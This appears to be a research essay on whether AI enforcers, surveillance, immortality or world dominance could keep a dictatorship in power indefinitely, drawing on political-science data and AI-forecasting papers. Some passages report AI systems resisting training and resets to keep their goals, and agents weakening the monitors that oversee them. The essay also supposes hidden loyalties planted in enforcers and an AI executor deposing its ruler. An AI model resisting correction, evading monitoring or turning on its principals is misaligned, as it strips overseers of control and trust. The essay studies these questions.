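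These are isolated examples, and they don't show that any model has kept its goals for long. But an AI system that protected its goals from training would probably keep them longer, which would help a regime if those goals were the intended ones. GLM-5.3 appeared to think it was protecting goals its developers wanted, and Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could preserve misaligned goals. A system whose goals had already drifted might protect the new ones in the same way, and it would then have a reason to resist resets meant to restore the old ones.

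## Could AI enforcers replace the people a ruler depends on?

No dictator can police, tax and feed a country alone. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Svolik describes two problems that follow from this. A dictator has to control the majority he excludes from power, and he has to stay on good terms with the allies who help him do it, such as generals and party bosses. No independent authority can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, so either side may resort to violence.

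The allies have been the greater danger. Svolik listed the authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional procedure. He could establish how 303 of them fell:

- regime insiders removed 205, or 68%;
- popular uprisings removed 32;
- 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise;
- assassins killed 20;
- foreign intervention removed 16.

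Another count, cited in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, attributes 246 of 374 irregular exits to coups, almost the same share. But coups have become rarer. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, extends Svolik's data to 2012 and covers every kind of exit. Military coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but coups removed fewer than 10% of those who lost office in the decade to 2012. The share who left amid a revolt rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War.

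A coup can also leave the regime in place. Leonid Brezhnev ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and the Communist Party went on ruling the Soviet Union. Replacing human allies with machines might therefore protect a ruler more than his regime. Some dictators have already brought their allies under control without machines, and their rule ended for other reasons. In Svolik's examples, Stalin died of a stroke, an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi, and a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein.

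A ruler's dependence on supporters also affects how he governs. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues define a leader's "winning coalition" as the smallest group whose support keeps him in power, and argue that leaders with larger coalitions put more effort into effective public policy. AI enforcers could shrink the coalition to a few engineers, or to nobody, leaving the ruler with less reason to govern well. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions how useful the idea of a winning coalition is in autocracies where formal institutions have little influence on who takes power. But even in those autocracies, somebody has to carry out the ruler's orders.

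### When soldiers stop obeying

In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him and demanded that he resign. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the square. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and he and his wife were shot after a summary military trial.

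*Why Civil Resistance Works*, by Stephan and Chenoweth, covers 323 violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. When a regime cracked down violently, large-scale defections by its security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. Such defections occurred in about 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones, so many campaigns won without them. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and bureaucrats can shift their loyalty even when soldiers don't, as happened in many of the 1989 revolutions. A regime that automated only its army would still depend on its clerks, railway workers and power-station engineers.

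Soldiers can also fail a ruler without changing sides. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2026) found that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and side-switching are more likely during violent campaigns.

Rulers can already reduce this risk, for example by dividing their forces into specialised bodies. Peace Science Digest summarises research in which moderate rather than minimal division cut the likelihood of defection in a given year of an opposition campaign from 76% to 14%. Even at 14% a year, the forces would have only about a 47% chance of staying loyal through five years of campaigns.

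### What changes if machines do the work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways security forces restrain a government. They can refuse particular orders, and if the government harms them or the people they come from, they can overthrow it or let others do so. Automating the forces would weaken both restraints.

*AGI and Lock-in* extends this reasoning from soldiers to the whole economy. If loyal AI systems can generate electricity, run the factories, administer the state and command the army, then strikes, boycotts and mass resignations couldn't seriously harm the regime. Opponents would have to take actively harmful steps, which the regime could watch for.

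The paper adds that a serious attempt to destabilise the regime would probably take many visibly dangerous steps, and that the regime could learn from each one it missed. Suppose the watchers miss 10% of dangerous steps, independently of one another, and a successful plot takes six. One plot in a million then gets through. With ten such plots a year, about ten would succeed in a million years. The regime would have a 90% chance of stopping every plot over that period only if each required eight steps. The misses might also not be independent, because a blind spot that hid one step from the watchers might hide all the others.

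All this assumes that the machines have taken over every essential job. If a few hundred people still had to maintain the chip factories, they could threaten to strike, and each of them would have more bargaining power than an ordinary soldier has now.

### Watching everyone, guarding the weapons, or designing the people

The most thorough arrangement in *AGI and Lock-in* assigns a loyal AI to watch each person constantly, which the paper describes as far more than a regime would need. Disloyal AI systems would be harder to watch than people, because a watcher may not understand what a more capable system is doing. The regime might therefore have to ban any AI more capable than its own.

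A regime could limit its control to the things that might threaten it: weapons powerful enough to challenge or destroy it, and unauthorised space travel, since people who escaped could build a rival civilisation. A regime with a large military lead would easily notice somebody building an army, and an attacker would have to destroy copies of its essential systems all over the world. The main uncertainty in the paper is about cybersecurity, because a hack might do worldwide damage to a highly centralised state but not to a decentralised one.

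A regime like this usually wouldn't need to restrict speech, because its critics couldn't threaten it. The paper gives two exceptions: ideas that might destabilise the AI enforcers themselves, and technologies, such as a superior form of AI, that might put the regime at a disadvantage. A regime that controlled only weapons and escape could keep the public out of power for a very long time without being totalitarian.

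In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that a dictator with advanced AI would be more likely to rule a population whose preferences had been chosen for it than secret dissidents like those in *The Handmaid's Tale*. The regime wouldn't need to watch such a population. Most new minds would be AI systems, whose makers could choose their preferences, and rulers could probably choose the preferences of human children too.

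A ruler could safely stop watching people only if he were certain of everyone's loyalty, which would be hard to achieve. A regime that designed its citizens to be loyal would still need another way to control the people already alive when it began, for at least a human lifetime. After that, if the design failed in one person in a million, a population of eight billion would include 8,000 potential rebels. So few people might be harmless, but a flaw common to the whole design would be more dangerous, because an argument that turned one citizen against the regime might turn billions. Designing a loyal population is another version of the alignment problem, and the regime would have to solve it again whenever it changed the design.

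### What would one watcher per person cost?

*AGI and Lock-in* uses a 2022 price of about $10 an hour to rent eight A100s, a type of AI chip. Together they perform roughly as many calculations per second as a human brain, or more. Renting them for a year costs about $87,600. One set for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's economic output in 2022.

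There wasn't enough hardware either. According to the paper, the chips available in 2022 were enough for at most a few million AI systems of this size. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, so eight billion sets of eight would need about 26 terawatts, roughly seven times the world's average electricity generation.

The paper reports that computation has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade. Extending that trend from 2022 gives a projected price, rather than a market price, of about $1 to $5 an hour for the same amount of computation in 2026.

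| | Price per watcher-hour | Yearly cost for eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 price | $10 | $700 trillion |
| 2026, if prices fell at the slow historical rate | $4.90 | $340 trillion |
| 2026, if prices fell at the fast historical rate | $1.00 | $72 trillion |
| A thousandfold fall from 2022 | $0.01 | $0.7 trillion |

World military spending was about $2.7 trillion in 2024, so a thousandfold fall in the cost of computing would make universal surveillance cheaper than the world's armed forces. At historical rates, that fall would take between 12 and 39 years from 2022. AGI might shorten that time by speeding up research, and it might also make the world much richer. These figures cover only the watchers' computing, and the regime would also have to pay for cameras and for robots to make arrests.

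A regime probably wouldn't need so many watchers. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180, plus a large network of informers. At that ratio, a worldwide force would need 44 million AI watchers. They would have cost about $3.9 trillion a year at the 2022 price, and would cost between $0.4 trillion and $1.9 trillion in 2026 under the same projection. Each watcher could work around the clock, about four times as many hours as a human officer.

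Cost is therefore a weak objection to the argument. But in 2026, a regime couldn't buy, at any price, an AI system that was both as capable as a human officer and reliably loyal.

### What has AI done for repression so far?

No state has yet replaced its police with AI systems, so the evidence comes from human police who use AI tools. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China, using data on 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and almost three million government procurement contracts, according to MIT News.

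Police bought more facial-recognition AI after local unrest, so comparing places with and without it could wrongly suggest that the technology causes protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which makes protests more or less likely on a given day whatever the police have bought. Where police had one standard deviation more AI (a measure of how much places typically differ), weather that favoured protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. The margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. One standard deviation more of AI and high-resolution cameras combined cut the effect by about half. AI bought by other government agencies made no clear difference, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

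Police departments also hired fewer officers a year after buying the technology and assigned more of their recruits to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is a small, early example of AI replacing enforcers, but people still staffed the desks and made the arrests. Beraja and colleagues say they are not claiming that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

A 2026 conference paper, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, separates the effects of cameras from those of facial recognition. Its author used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street images from China, then compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on the total number of protests in a city. They discouraged protests within about 200 metres, but may have moved some of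 them nearby. The paper's explanation is that facial recognition lets police identify organisers and stop them before a protest grows. But these are associations, and cities with more facial recognition may differ in other ways that affect protest.

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that prediction can never give a regime full control, because real threats are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a threat, and a system classifies 99% of people correctly. In a population of a million, it catches 99 of the 100 threats but also flags 9,999 innocent people. If the regime acts on every alarm, it makes enemies, and if it raises the threshold for an alarm, it misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian say more computing power can't change this arithmetic.

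Cheap AI investigators could change this by checking everyone the system flagged. A second test, as accurate as the first and independent of it, would leave 98 real threats and 100 innocent people. A third would leave 97 threats and one innocent person. Human police could rarely afford to investigate so many people this carefully. But repeated testing would only work this well if the tests made different mistakes. Three systems that all misread the same slang would miss the same plotters and flag the same bystanders.

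Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that citizens learn to avoid whatever the system looks for, by leaving their phones at home or using coded language. This would remain a problem for any system that relied on such signals. Their other objection is that officials distort the data. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly changed the covid health codes of bank depositors to red, which stopped them from travelling to a protest. Local officials may also hide unrest to look competent, or exaggerate threats to look loyal. AI officials that really shared the regime's goals would have no careers to protect, so this objection mostly applies to regimes that still employ people.

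Iran is the clearest recent test of a surveillance state. The government had installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but surveillance did not prevent millions of people from joining protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to extreme violence, including live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000. The regime survived because enough armed men were willing to shoot, whereas Ceaușescu fell because his army was unwilling to. AI enforcers would matter most when a ruler needs someone to shoot protesters, and studies of facial recognition provide little evidence of how such enforcers would behave.

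### Whose orders would the enforcers follow?

A ruler would first have to install AI enforcers without provoking the people they would replace. His generals could see the danger and remove him while they still had an army. Svolik's account of how Stalin escaped his allies' control suggests that the generals might wait too long. Allies can deter a dictator only by threatening to rebel, and they hesitate when they aren't sure a rebellion would succeed. A dictator who takes power a little at a time may eventually have so much that they can't stop him. A ruler could automate his forces in the same way, starting with border patrols and ending with the palace guard.

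A ruler with AI enforcers would depend on whoever built them. Engineers who trained the enforcers or could update their software might give them a hidden loyalty to a company, a foreign government or the engineers themselves. With no human generals to oppose them, the engineers might find a coup easier than any general had. The ruler could have rival teams build separate systems to check one another, much as rulers now divide their security forces, but he would then need people or machines he trusted to judge between them.

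*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that machines cannot be loyal because nobody can threaten or punish them, and concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It also predicts that AI will leave these states with more unemployed and disaffected citizens. The point about punishment is weaker than it looks, because rulers threaten people who have aims of their own, and an AI that had only the intended goals would not need threatening. But if its goals were wrong, a ruler who couldn't frighten it would have to retrain it or shut it down, and he might need its cooperation to do either.

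AI systems can also undermine their operators without planning to rebel. In October 2026 OpenAI described cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. An AI enforcer that did this might keep making arrests while its ruler could no longer tell whether it was still following his orders.

Human armies rarely disobey all at once. If each of 100,000 soldiers had an independent 10% chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, about 10,000 would refuse, and the other 90,000 would probably be enough. If 100,000 identical AI soldiers had a 10% chance of all refusing for the same reason, the average number of refusals would be the same, but the ruler would have a one in ten chance of having no army. He could reduce that risk by using several different designs, but they might interpret his orders differently, which could again leave him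 with armed subordinates who disagreed with one another.

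## What changes if no one ever has to succeed the ruler?

A dictator whose AI enforcers never desert him will still die, and somebody else will command them. If they obey whoever holds the office, his successor can use them to dismantle everything he built. Caplan thinks succession is the main weakness of totalitarian regimes. In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, a preview of his chapter, he concludes that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

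Caplan's main evidence, besides China's reforms after Mao, is that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953. No invasion or uprising had removed either man. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, report that Caplan gave an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had never died. Over the 65 years from 1953 to 2018, that implies a risk of losing power of about 0.34% a year, which happens to match the failure rate of the average empire in Ciliberti's database. So even if Caplan is right, an undying Stalin would rule for only about 300 years on average, unless he found ways to reduce the other risks.

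Mao's death did not guarantee reform. In Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), the political scientist Minxin Pei says that Deng Xiaoping had to share authority with a rival, Chen Yun. Deng wanted capitalism under one-party rule. Chen firmly opposed economic liberalisation and wanted to return to the totalitarianism of the 1950s, without the frenzy of the Cultural Revolution. Both men would have kept the party in power but used that power very differently.

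Caplan also says, in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, so prospects stay bleak until the whole founding generation has died. Deng doesn't quite fit this, because he had joined the party in the 1920s and fought in its revolution, yet Mao's death was enough to let him change China's course.

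### Three ways to avoid a successor

A ruler could leave his wishes to an AI that carries them out after his death. North Korea tried something similar without AI when its 1998 constitution named Kim Il-Sung eternal president, four years after he died. But his living descendants decide what he would have wanted. An AI executor could overrule them if safeguards like those described earlier kept its goals stable.

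The ruler would have to build this executor during his lifetime, which would make it his designated heir. Most autocrats avoid naming an heir, because the heir might gather enough support to take over early, or the elite might rebel against the choice (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, *After Putin*, 2022). Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to a chosen successor in 2019 but kept much of his power as head of the security council. In January 2022 the successor forced him out of that post and arrested his allies. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing his wife to succeed him.

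An AI executor with no ambitions of its own might still try to replace the ageing ruler if it judged that it could serve his goals better than he could. His generals might also depose him before the handover, as Mugabe's did, so he would be safer if he first replaced them with AI enforcers.

Alternatively, the ruler could stop ageing. Wiblin and Harris say that Stalin had a programme to make himself immortal. In September 2025, a live microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping talking about organ transplants and the prospect of people living to 150. According to Nyrup's *The Case Against Eternal Life*, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Medical progress is one of three explanations he considers.

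A ruler who didn't age could still die in an accident or be assassinated. Ten-year-olds in rich countries have about the lowest death rate of any age group, roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. A ruler with that death rate at every age would live about 10,000 years on average and have practically no chance of reaching a million.

A digital copy of the ruler could last much longer, because a regime can store backups in many places. In MacAskill's example for Forethought, Stalin either uploads his mind or trains an AGI to imitate his personality very closely, then fills the Politburo and the police with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could persist indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. Stalin would need no successor, and all his subordinates would be copies of him.

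### How many extra years would a dictator get?

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated how much longer dictators would rule if they didn't age. He used databases of political leaders and a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how factors such as age change a leader's chance of losing power at any given time. He told Wiblin that authoritarian leaders ruled for about 12 years on average and would rule only four years longer without ageing.

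The gain is small because dictators usually lose power for other reasons first. In Sandberg's account, a new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of falling. The risk drops as he gets rid of his competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. Most dictators fall to the dangerous people around them, and relatively few die peacefully. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the four-year estimate as a reason to doubt that succession matters as much as Caplan thinks.

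However, dictators who have held power for a long time are more worrying than the average one. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied the 181 leaders of all 123 non-monarchical authoritarian regimes that held power at any point between 1992 and 2019. Among leaders who had ruled for at least 20 years, death in office was the most common way to leave power, at 31%. It accounted for half of the exits among those who were also at least 65 and had concentrated power in their own hands. Revolts removed 24% of all the long-serving leaders, and coups only 10%. A ruler who has already defeated his rivals therefore has much more to gain from a cure for ageing than the average dictator.

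The gain would be larger still if AI had removed the other dangers. A rough calculation from Sandberg's figures shows why. If we treat every danger as a constant yearly risk, a 12-year average means a total risk of 1/12 a year, and a 16-year average without ageing means 1/16. Ageing accounts for the difference, which is 1/48, or about 2% a year. A ruler who eliminated everything except ageing would last 48 years on average. Ending ageing would then remove the only limit left, whereas for today's average dictator it adds four years. (The risk from ageing really rises with age, so 48 years is only a rough figure.)

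### What happens to a regime when its dictator dies?

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, argue that a dictator's death in office seldom leads to a new regime. They examined all 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012, according to a Michigan State University summary, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). The regime remained intact through the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when a leader left another way. Coups occurred in 6% of the years in which a dictator died in office, compared with 32% for other exits, according to Good Authority. Even in dictatorships built around one person, the regime survives the leader's death about 80% of the time, according to Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023).

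Their explanation is that a dictator who stays in power until he dies must have kept his followers loyal. Those followers like the system and the privileges it gives them, so they have a strong incentive to agree on a successor quickly.

Comparing a ruler's death with other exits, such as coups, makes death look safer for a regime than it is. Coups and civil wars often happen because someone wants to bring the regime down, so it isn't surprising that fewer regimes survive them. To measure the effect of a death, we would need to know what would have happened if the same ruler had lived. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken came closer to this by comparing successful assassinations with failed attempts. NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008) reports that a country whose autocrat was killed was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following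 year than one whose autocrat survived an attempt. An assassin can strike before a ruler has secured his followers' loyalty, so this result may not apply to rulers who die naturally in old age.

Succession is a small danger to a dictatorship in any one decade, but an 87% survival rate is far too low for a regime to last a million years. If each ruler's death carried a 13% risk of ending the regime, it would have only an even chance of surviving five deaths, and about one chance in a million of surviving 100. With a new ruler every 25 years, a million years would require 40,000 successions. To have a 90% chance of surviving them all, the regime would need to reduce the risk at each one to about 1 in 380,000. Some of the regimes in the 13% would have fallen anyway, but that hardly affects the conclusion.

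### The same regime with different aims

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested whether a leader's death changes what happens in a country, even if the regime survives. They studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, because the timing of such deaths is close to random. For each leader, they compared economic growth in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after.

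Growth changed significantly more than usual around these deaths. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth. The effect was larger in autocracies, at 2.1 points, and they detected none in democracies. Growth in China averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. In Mozambique the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who had nationalised all private land. After his death in 1986, his successor turned to free markets and multi-party democracy, and growth averaged 2.4%.

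Across all the deaths, growth was about as likely to get worse as better, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Each succession is therefore a risk for a ruler who wants his policies to outlive him, but his subjects can't count on gaining from it.

This evidence helps show how Kendall-Taylor and Frantz could be right and Caplan could be too. They ask whether the same group is still in power, while he asks whether that group is still doing the same things, and China after Mao fits both accounts. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially one who ruled for at least 20 years. They caution that this may be partly a return to normal, because long-serving rulers tend to become more repressive towards the end. The easing can also be temporary, as it was in the Soviet Union, where Khrushchev relaxed Stalin's controls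 and Brezhnev tightened them again.

Two findings complicate Caplan's argument. Jones and Olken found that leaders' deaths had strong effects on growth among autocrats who ruled without political parties, but found no effects among those who had parties, as Stalin and Mao did. This suggests that a party can often preserve policy from one leader to the next, although each group had so few deaths that the study could easily have missed a real effect. A later study by the economists Easterly and Pennings found individual leaders with statistically significant effects on growth no more often in non-democratic countries than in democratic ones. Growth is also only an indirect measure of a regime's aims, since a new ruler could raise it by pursuing the old aims more competently.

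### Would an undying ruler keep the same aims?

Hanson's point that firms and nations outlive their values is also a reason to doubt that an immortal ruler would keep a regime stable. In his review for Overcoming Bias, he adds that software can last indefinitely but "consistently rots". He also argues that immortality wouldn't let anyone take over the world, since it's easy to imagine a world of competing immortals.

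A reader answered that firms do age, because their founders leave and their secrets get lost or diluted. If so, firms change partly because they keep replacing their people, which makes them weaker evidence about an institution whose staff never leave. Software is also a doubtful example. A stored program stays the same until somebody rewrites it, and it "rots" mostly because the systems around it change. A regime could forbid rewriting, but it would still have to deal with a changing world.

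Hanson's best example is individual people, who change their values without anyone replacing them. Lenin suppressed private trade during the Russian civil war, then legalised it in 1921. An immortal ruler who made one such reversal a century would make 10,000 in a million years. He might also forget why he wanted power. Sandberg told Wiblin that a brain may eventually run out of room and start to lose old memories, though nobody seems to have reached that limit yet.

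The argument therefore needs fixed goals as well as immortality, and *AGI and Lock-in* tries to supply both. In its scenario, the regime preserves its AI systems by copying them, and keeps their goals fixed by repeatedly checking the systems against stored originals. A living human ruler has no such check unless he agrees to one. MacAskill suggests that people may one day be able to edit their own minds to make their beliefs permanent, but a ruler would have to want to do this.

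If the ruler is copied instead, the copies might fight over which of them is in charge. Copies of Stalin, for example, would each know how ruthless the others were, since the original had many of his closest colleagues shot. They would begin with identical memories, but one in the Kremlin and one guarding a Siberian border post would soon have different experiences and grievances.

Engineers could alter the copies so that each wanted the original to rule. But they would have to get the alteration exactly right, which is another version of the alignment problem, in a mind they didn't design. Resetting the copies every month would stop them from diverging, but each reset would also restore the ambition Stalin had on the day of the first scan.

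## How could the regime hold off rivals and outsiders?

A regime with loyal AI enforcers and no succession to worry about can still lose a war. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses rivals only in the case of a dominant institution, which by definition has no strong rivals and can make any number of reliably loyal AI systems. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that nobody on Earth could overthrow such an institution, which is plausible, but mostly because of these assumptions.

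Other premises depend on the same assumption. A dominant regime can safely spend years checking each new AI system, ban research that might unsettle its AI's goals, or halt technological development altogether, but a regime with powerful neighbours can't. Suppose a regime with such neighbours fights one major war a century and has a 1% chance of losing each. It would have about a 37% chance of surviving the first 100 wars and practically no chance of surviving the 10,000 it would fight in a million years. To have a 90% chance of surviving all 10,000, its risk of losing each war would have to be about one in 95,000.

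### Conquest with a lead in AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this might happen. A state builds an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, makes 10,000 copies, and sets them to improving AI. Even if progress becomes only ten times faster, the state gets a decade of development in a year. It might then find a way to locate all its rivals' nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to shoot down any missile they fired in retaliation. The million-year argument needs an advantage this large, because rivals with usable nuclear weapons could still contest the state's power.

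Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that rivals would wait for this to happen. They expect any open bid for dominance to provoke sabotage, from covert cyberattacks on the AI project to missile strikes on its data centres, which are easy to spot by satellite. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The possibility that rivals would attack first is the best reason to doubt the conquest route, but they would have to notice the project in time and dare to attack a stronger state. The historical examples cited for such an attack offer little support. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both got the bomb.

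A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy in which AI does all the work, so that output can buy more labour and bigger economies grow faster. In the simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose a bloc starts with 60% of world output and doesn't trade with the rest. When the bloc's economy has grown tenfold, the rest of the world's has grown only 2.5-fold, and the bloc has 86% of world output. When the bloc's has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%. A country that starts below half can't do this, because the others can trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter of world output, but it and its allies have more than half.

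The leading country would have difficulty holding off rivals because they can copy its technology. For example, American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and Germany would then have those robots and the ones they build next. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. That might take a coup by a small group that wanted dominance more than wealth, or an alliance determined to outgrow its authoritarian rivals.

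In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that leaks and spying happen at human speed. If secrets take two years to leak and the leader is advancing at 100 times the normal pace, its rivals are 200 years of ordinary progress behind. But this assumes that the rivals still work at human speed, which they wouldn't if they could buy or copy the leader's AI. According to researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, some analysts expect early leads in AGI to erode, as leads in earlier technologies did, while others think a leader could entrench itself permanently.

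### Capturing a world government

Caplan considers movement towards world government the great political danger, and warned on Econlib in 2008 that people who want one to deal with global catastrophes could be preparing the way for totalitarianism. In his profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare describes how countries could give a global body surveillance and enforcement powers to control dangerous technologies. A totalitarian group could then take over that body, as such groups have taken over democratic states, and no foreign army would be left to remove them.

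But somebody has to create the world government first, and countries have so far given global institutions only weak enforcement powers. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a global democratic government is unlikely to be feasible because the United States would have to give up so much power.

The same note describes how a world government could arise without anyone intending to create one. The first project to build AGI would decide whom its AI obeys, and by default the AI would obey the project's own governing board. If the AI then improved fast enough, the project could automate almost the whole economy and disarm every other military, so a would-be dictator would need to control only the board.

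Governments could try to prevent such a regime. A company's own government could seize the project, and foreign governments could demand copies of the AI by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. This pressure would work less well against a group of countries that controlled the whole chip supply chain. A joint project would be harder for one member to turn into an autocracy, but if one succeeded, outsiders would have less power to stop it.

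### Agreement among the great powers

Finnveden and colleagues' claim depends on an agreement among most of the world's economic and military powers. They don't think administration would be the obstacle, since China already governs close to a fifth of humanity. They expect that getting the powers to agree would be much harder than paying for the institution.

States find it hard to rely on one another's promises. In 1849 Russia sent troops to save the Austrian emperor from a revolution in Hungary, but five years later Austria sided against Russia in the Crimean War. Finnveden and colleagues speculate that rival powers could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise between their aims, then give those systems enough military force to uphold it. An AI with the compromise as its goal would not abandon it when the powers' interests shifted.

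However, the powers would have to trust the AI before arming it, and each would worry that another had tampered with the design or kept a secret army. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar objection to a voluntary halt in AI development. They expect that if the two sides couldn't verify compliance, each would keep developing AI for fear that the other was doing so in secret.

An agreement also seems unlikely to create a world tyranny, because each power would want protection from the others. But the agreement might protect only governments. A group of dictators could agree that their shared AI would keep all of them in power.

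### What the regime must deny to everyone else

Besides guarding against weapons of mass destruction and escape into space, a dominant institution would have to deny others the means to build a rival of similar strength, perhaps with better AI. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to take few resources, because the institution's loyal AI systems could far outnumber everyone who might oppose it. They add that any civilisation has to protect itself from weapons that could destroy it, so some of this effort would be needed even without lock-in.

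To prevent rival AI, a regime could start by controlling the chips needed to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced AI chips as they track uranium, so that terrorists and rogue states can't get them. A dominant regime could use the same records to keep chips from anyone it chose. But if researchers found ways to run powerful AI on fewer chips, the regime would have to monitor ever smaller computers or ban the research.

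A regime might find it harder to stop people from leaving for space in a rich economy. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill says that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could probably send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Dividing an hour of that output among 100 billion stars gives each star about eight days of humanity's current energy use. Nobody could divert that much unnoticed today, but an economy that used a thousand times more energy would use the same amount in about 12 minutes. One missed launch could be enough to establish a rival, since MacAskill's craft would carry an AGI and tiny robots able to build an industrial base on arrival. The regime could remove the danger by settling all the accessible territory first.

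Finnveden and colleagues' main doubt is about cyberattack, and it remains because copies of the institution all over the world may share one software flaw. Hendrycks and colleagues write that attackers often have the advantage against power grids and water systems. Operators can't easily shut these systems down for repairs, so known flaws stay unfixed for years, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed.

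A regime that wanted its AI never to change would have a similar problem. Security requires frequent updates, but every update to an AI enforcer could shift its goals. If the software hardly changed, though, the regime could spend centuries searching it for flaws, and any flaw it fixed without adding another would be gone for good. Even so, if hackers made 1,000 serious attempts a year, a regime that wanted a 90% chance of surviving them for a million years would have to keep each attempt's chance of bringing it down to about one in 10 billion or less.

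### One locked-in country among others

Clare suggests that totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future by taking over one very powerful country and staying in power there. MacAskill agrees that a single country could use AGI to lock in its institutions, but says the lock-in would last indefinitely only if the country later came to dominate the world or could keep a stable share of global power.

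Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2009 that with nuclear weapons and strict internal security, Soviet communism "could have lasted forever". But a nuclear arsenal protects a country only while its enemies can't destroy the arsenal or shoot down its missiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues say AI might make both possible. The country would therefore have to keep up with its rivals' technology, so it couldn't choose stagnation, which Finnveden and colleagues consider the easiest way to stay unchanged for millions of years.

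Caplan blames the example of richer neighbours for Soviet party members' loss of faith in their system. Such examples would still threaten a regime whose human leaders could change its course. They would matter much less if AI systems with fixed goals held power, because Western living standards would not lead a machine built to preserve communism to abandon it. If the regime shut its people in, it might also avoid the stagnation Caplan expects, because its AI could do the research and run the factories. But news from abroad could still cause goal drift. In the investment experiment described earlier, news of successful competitors was part of the pressure that drew AI models away from their assigned goals.

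Outsiders can also force a regime to change without persuading anyone. Japan almost completely gave up guns during its long isolation. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government began to adopt them again, presumably because it feared a war with better-equipped foreigners. Even an AI that remained perfectly loyal to its founders might make the same decision and have to give up any founding rule that left the country defenceless.

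### AI-enforced treaties and strong defences

Several locked-in countries could try to make peace permanent. MacAskill imagines two countries that build every military and police AI to obey a treaty between them. Each would have to verify that the other's AIs were built this way. He thinks future tools for reading an AI's internal workings could make this possible in principle. Each country would also have to check the other for secret factories, which could produce an army that wasn't built to obey the treaty.

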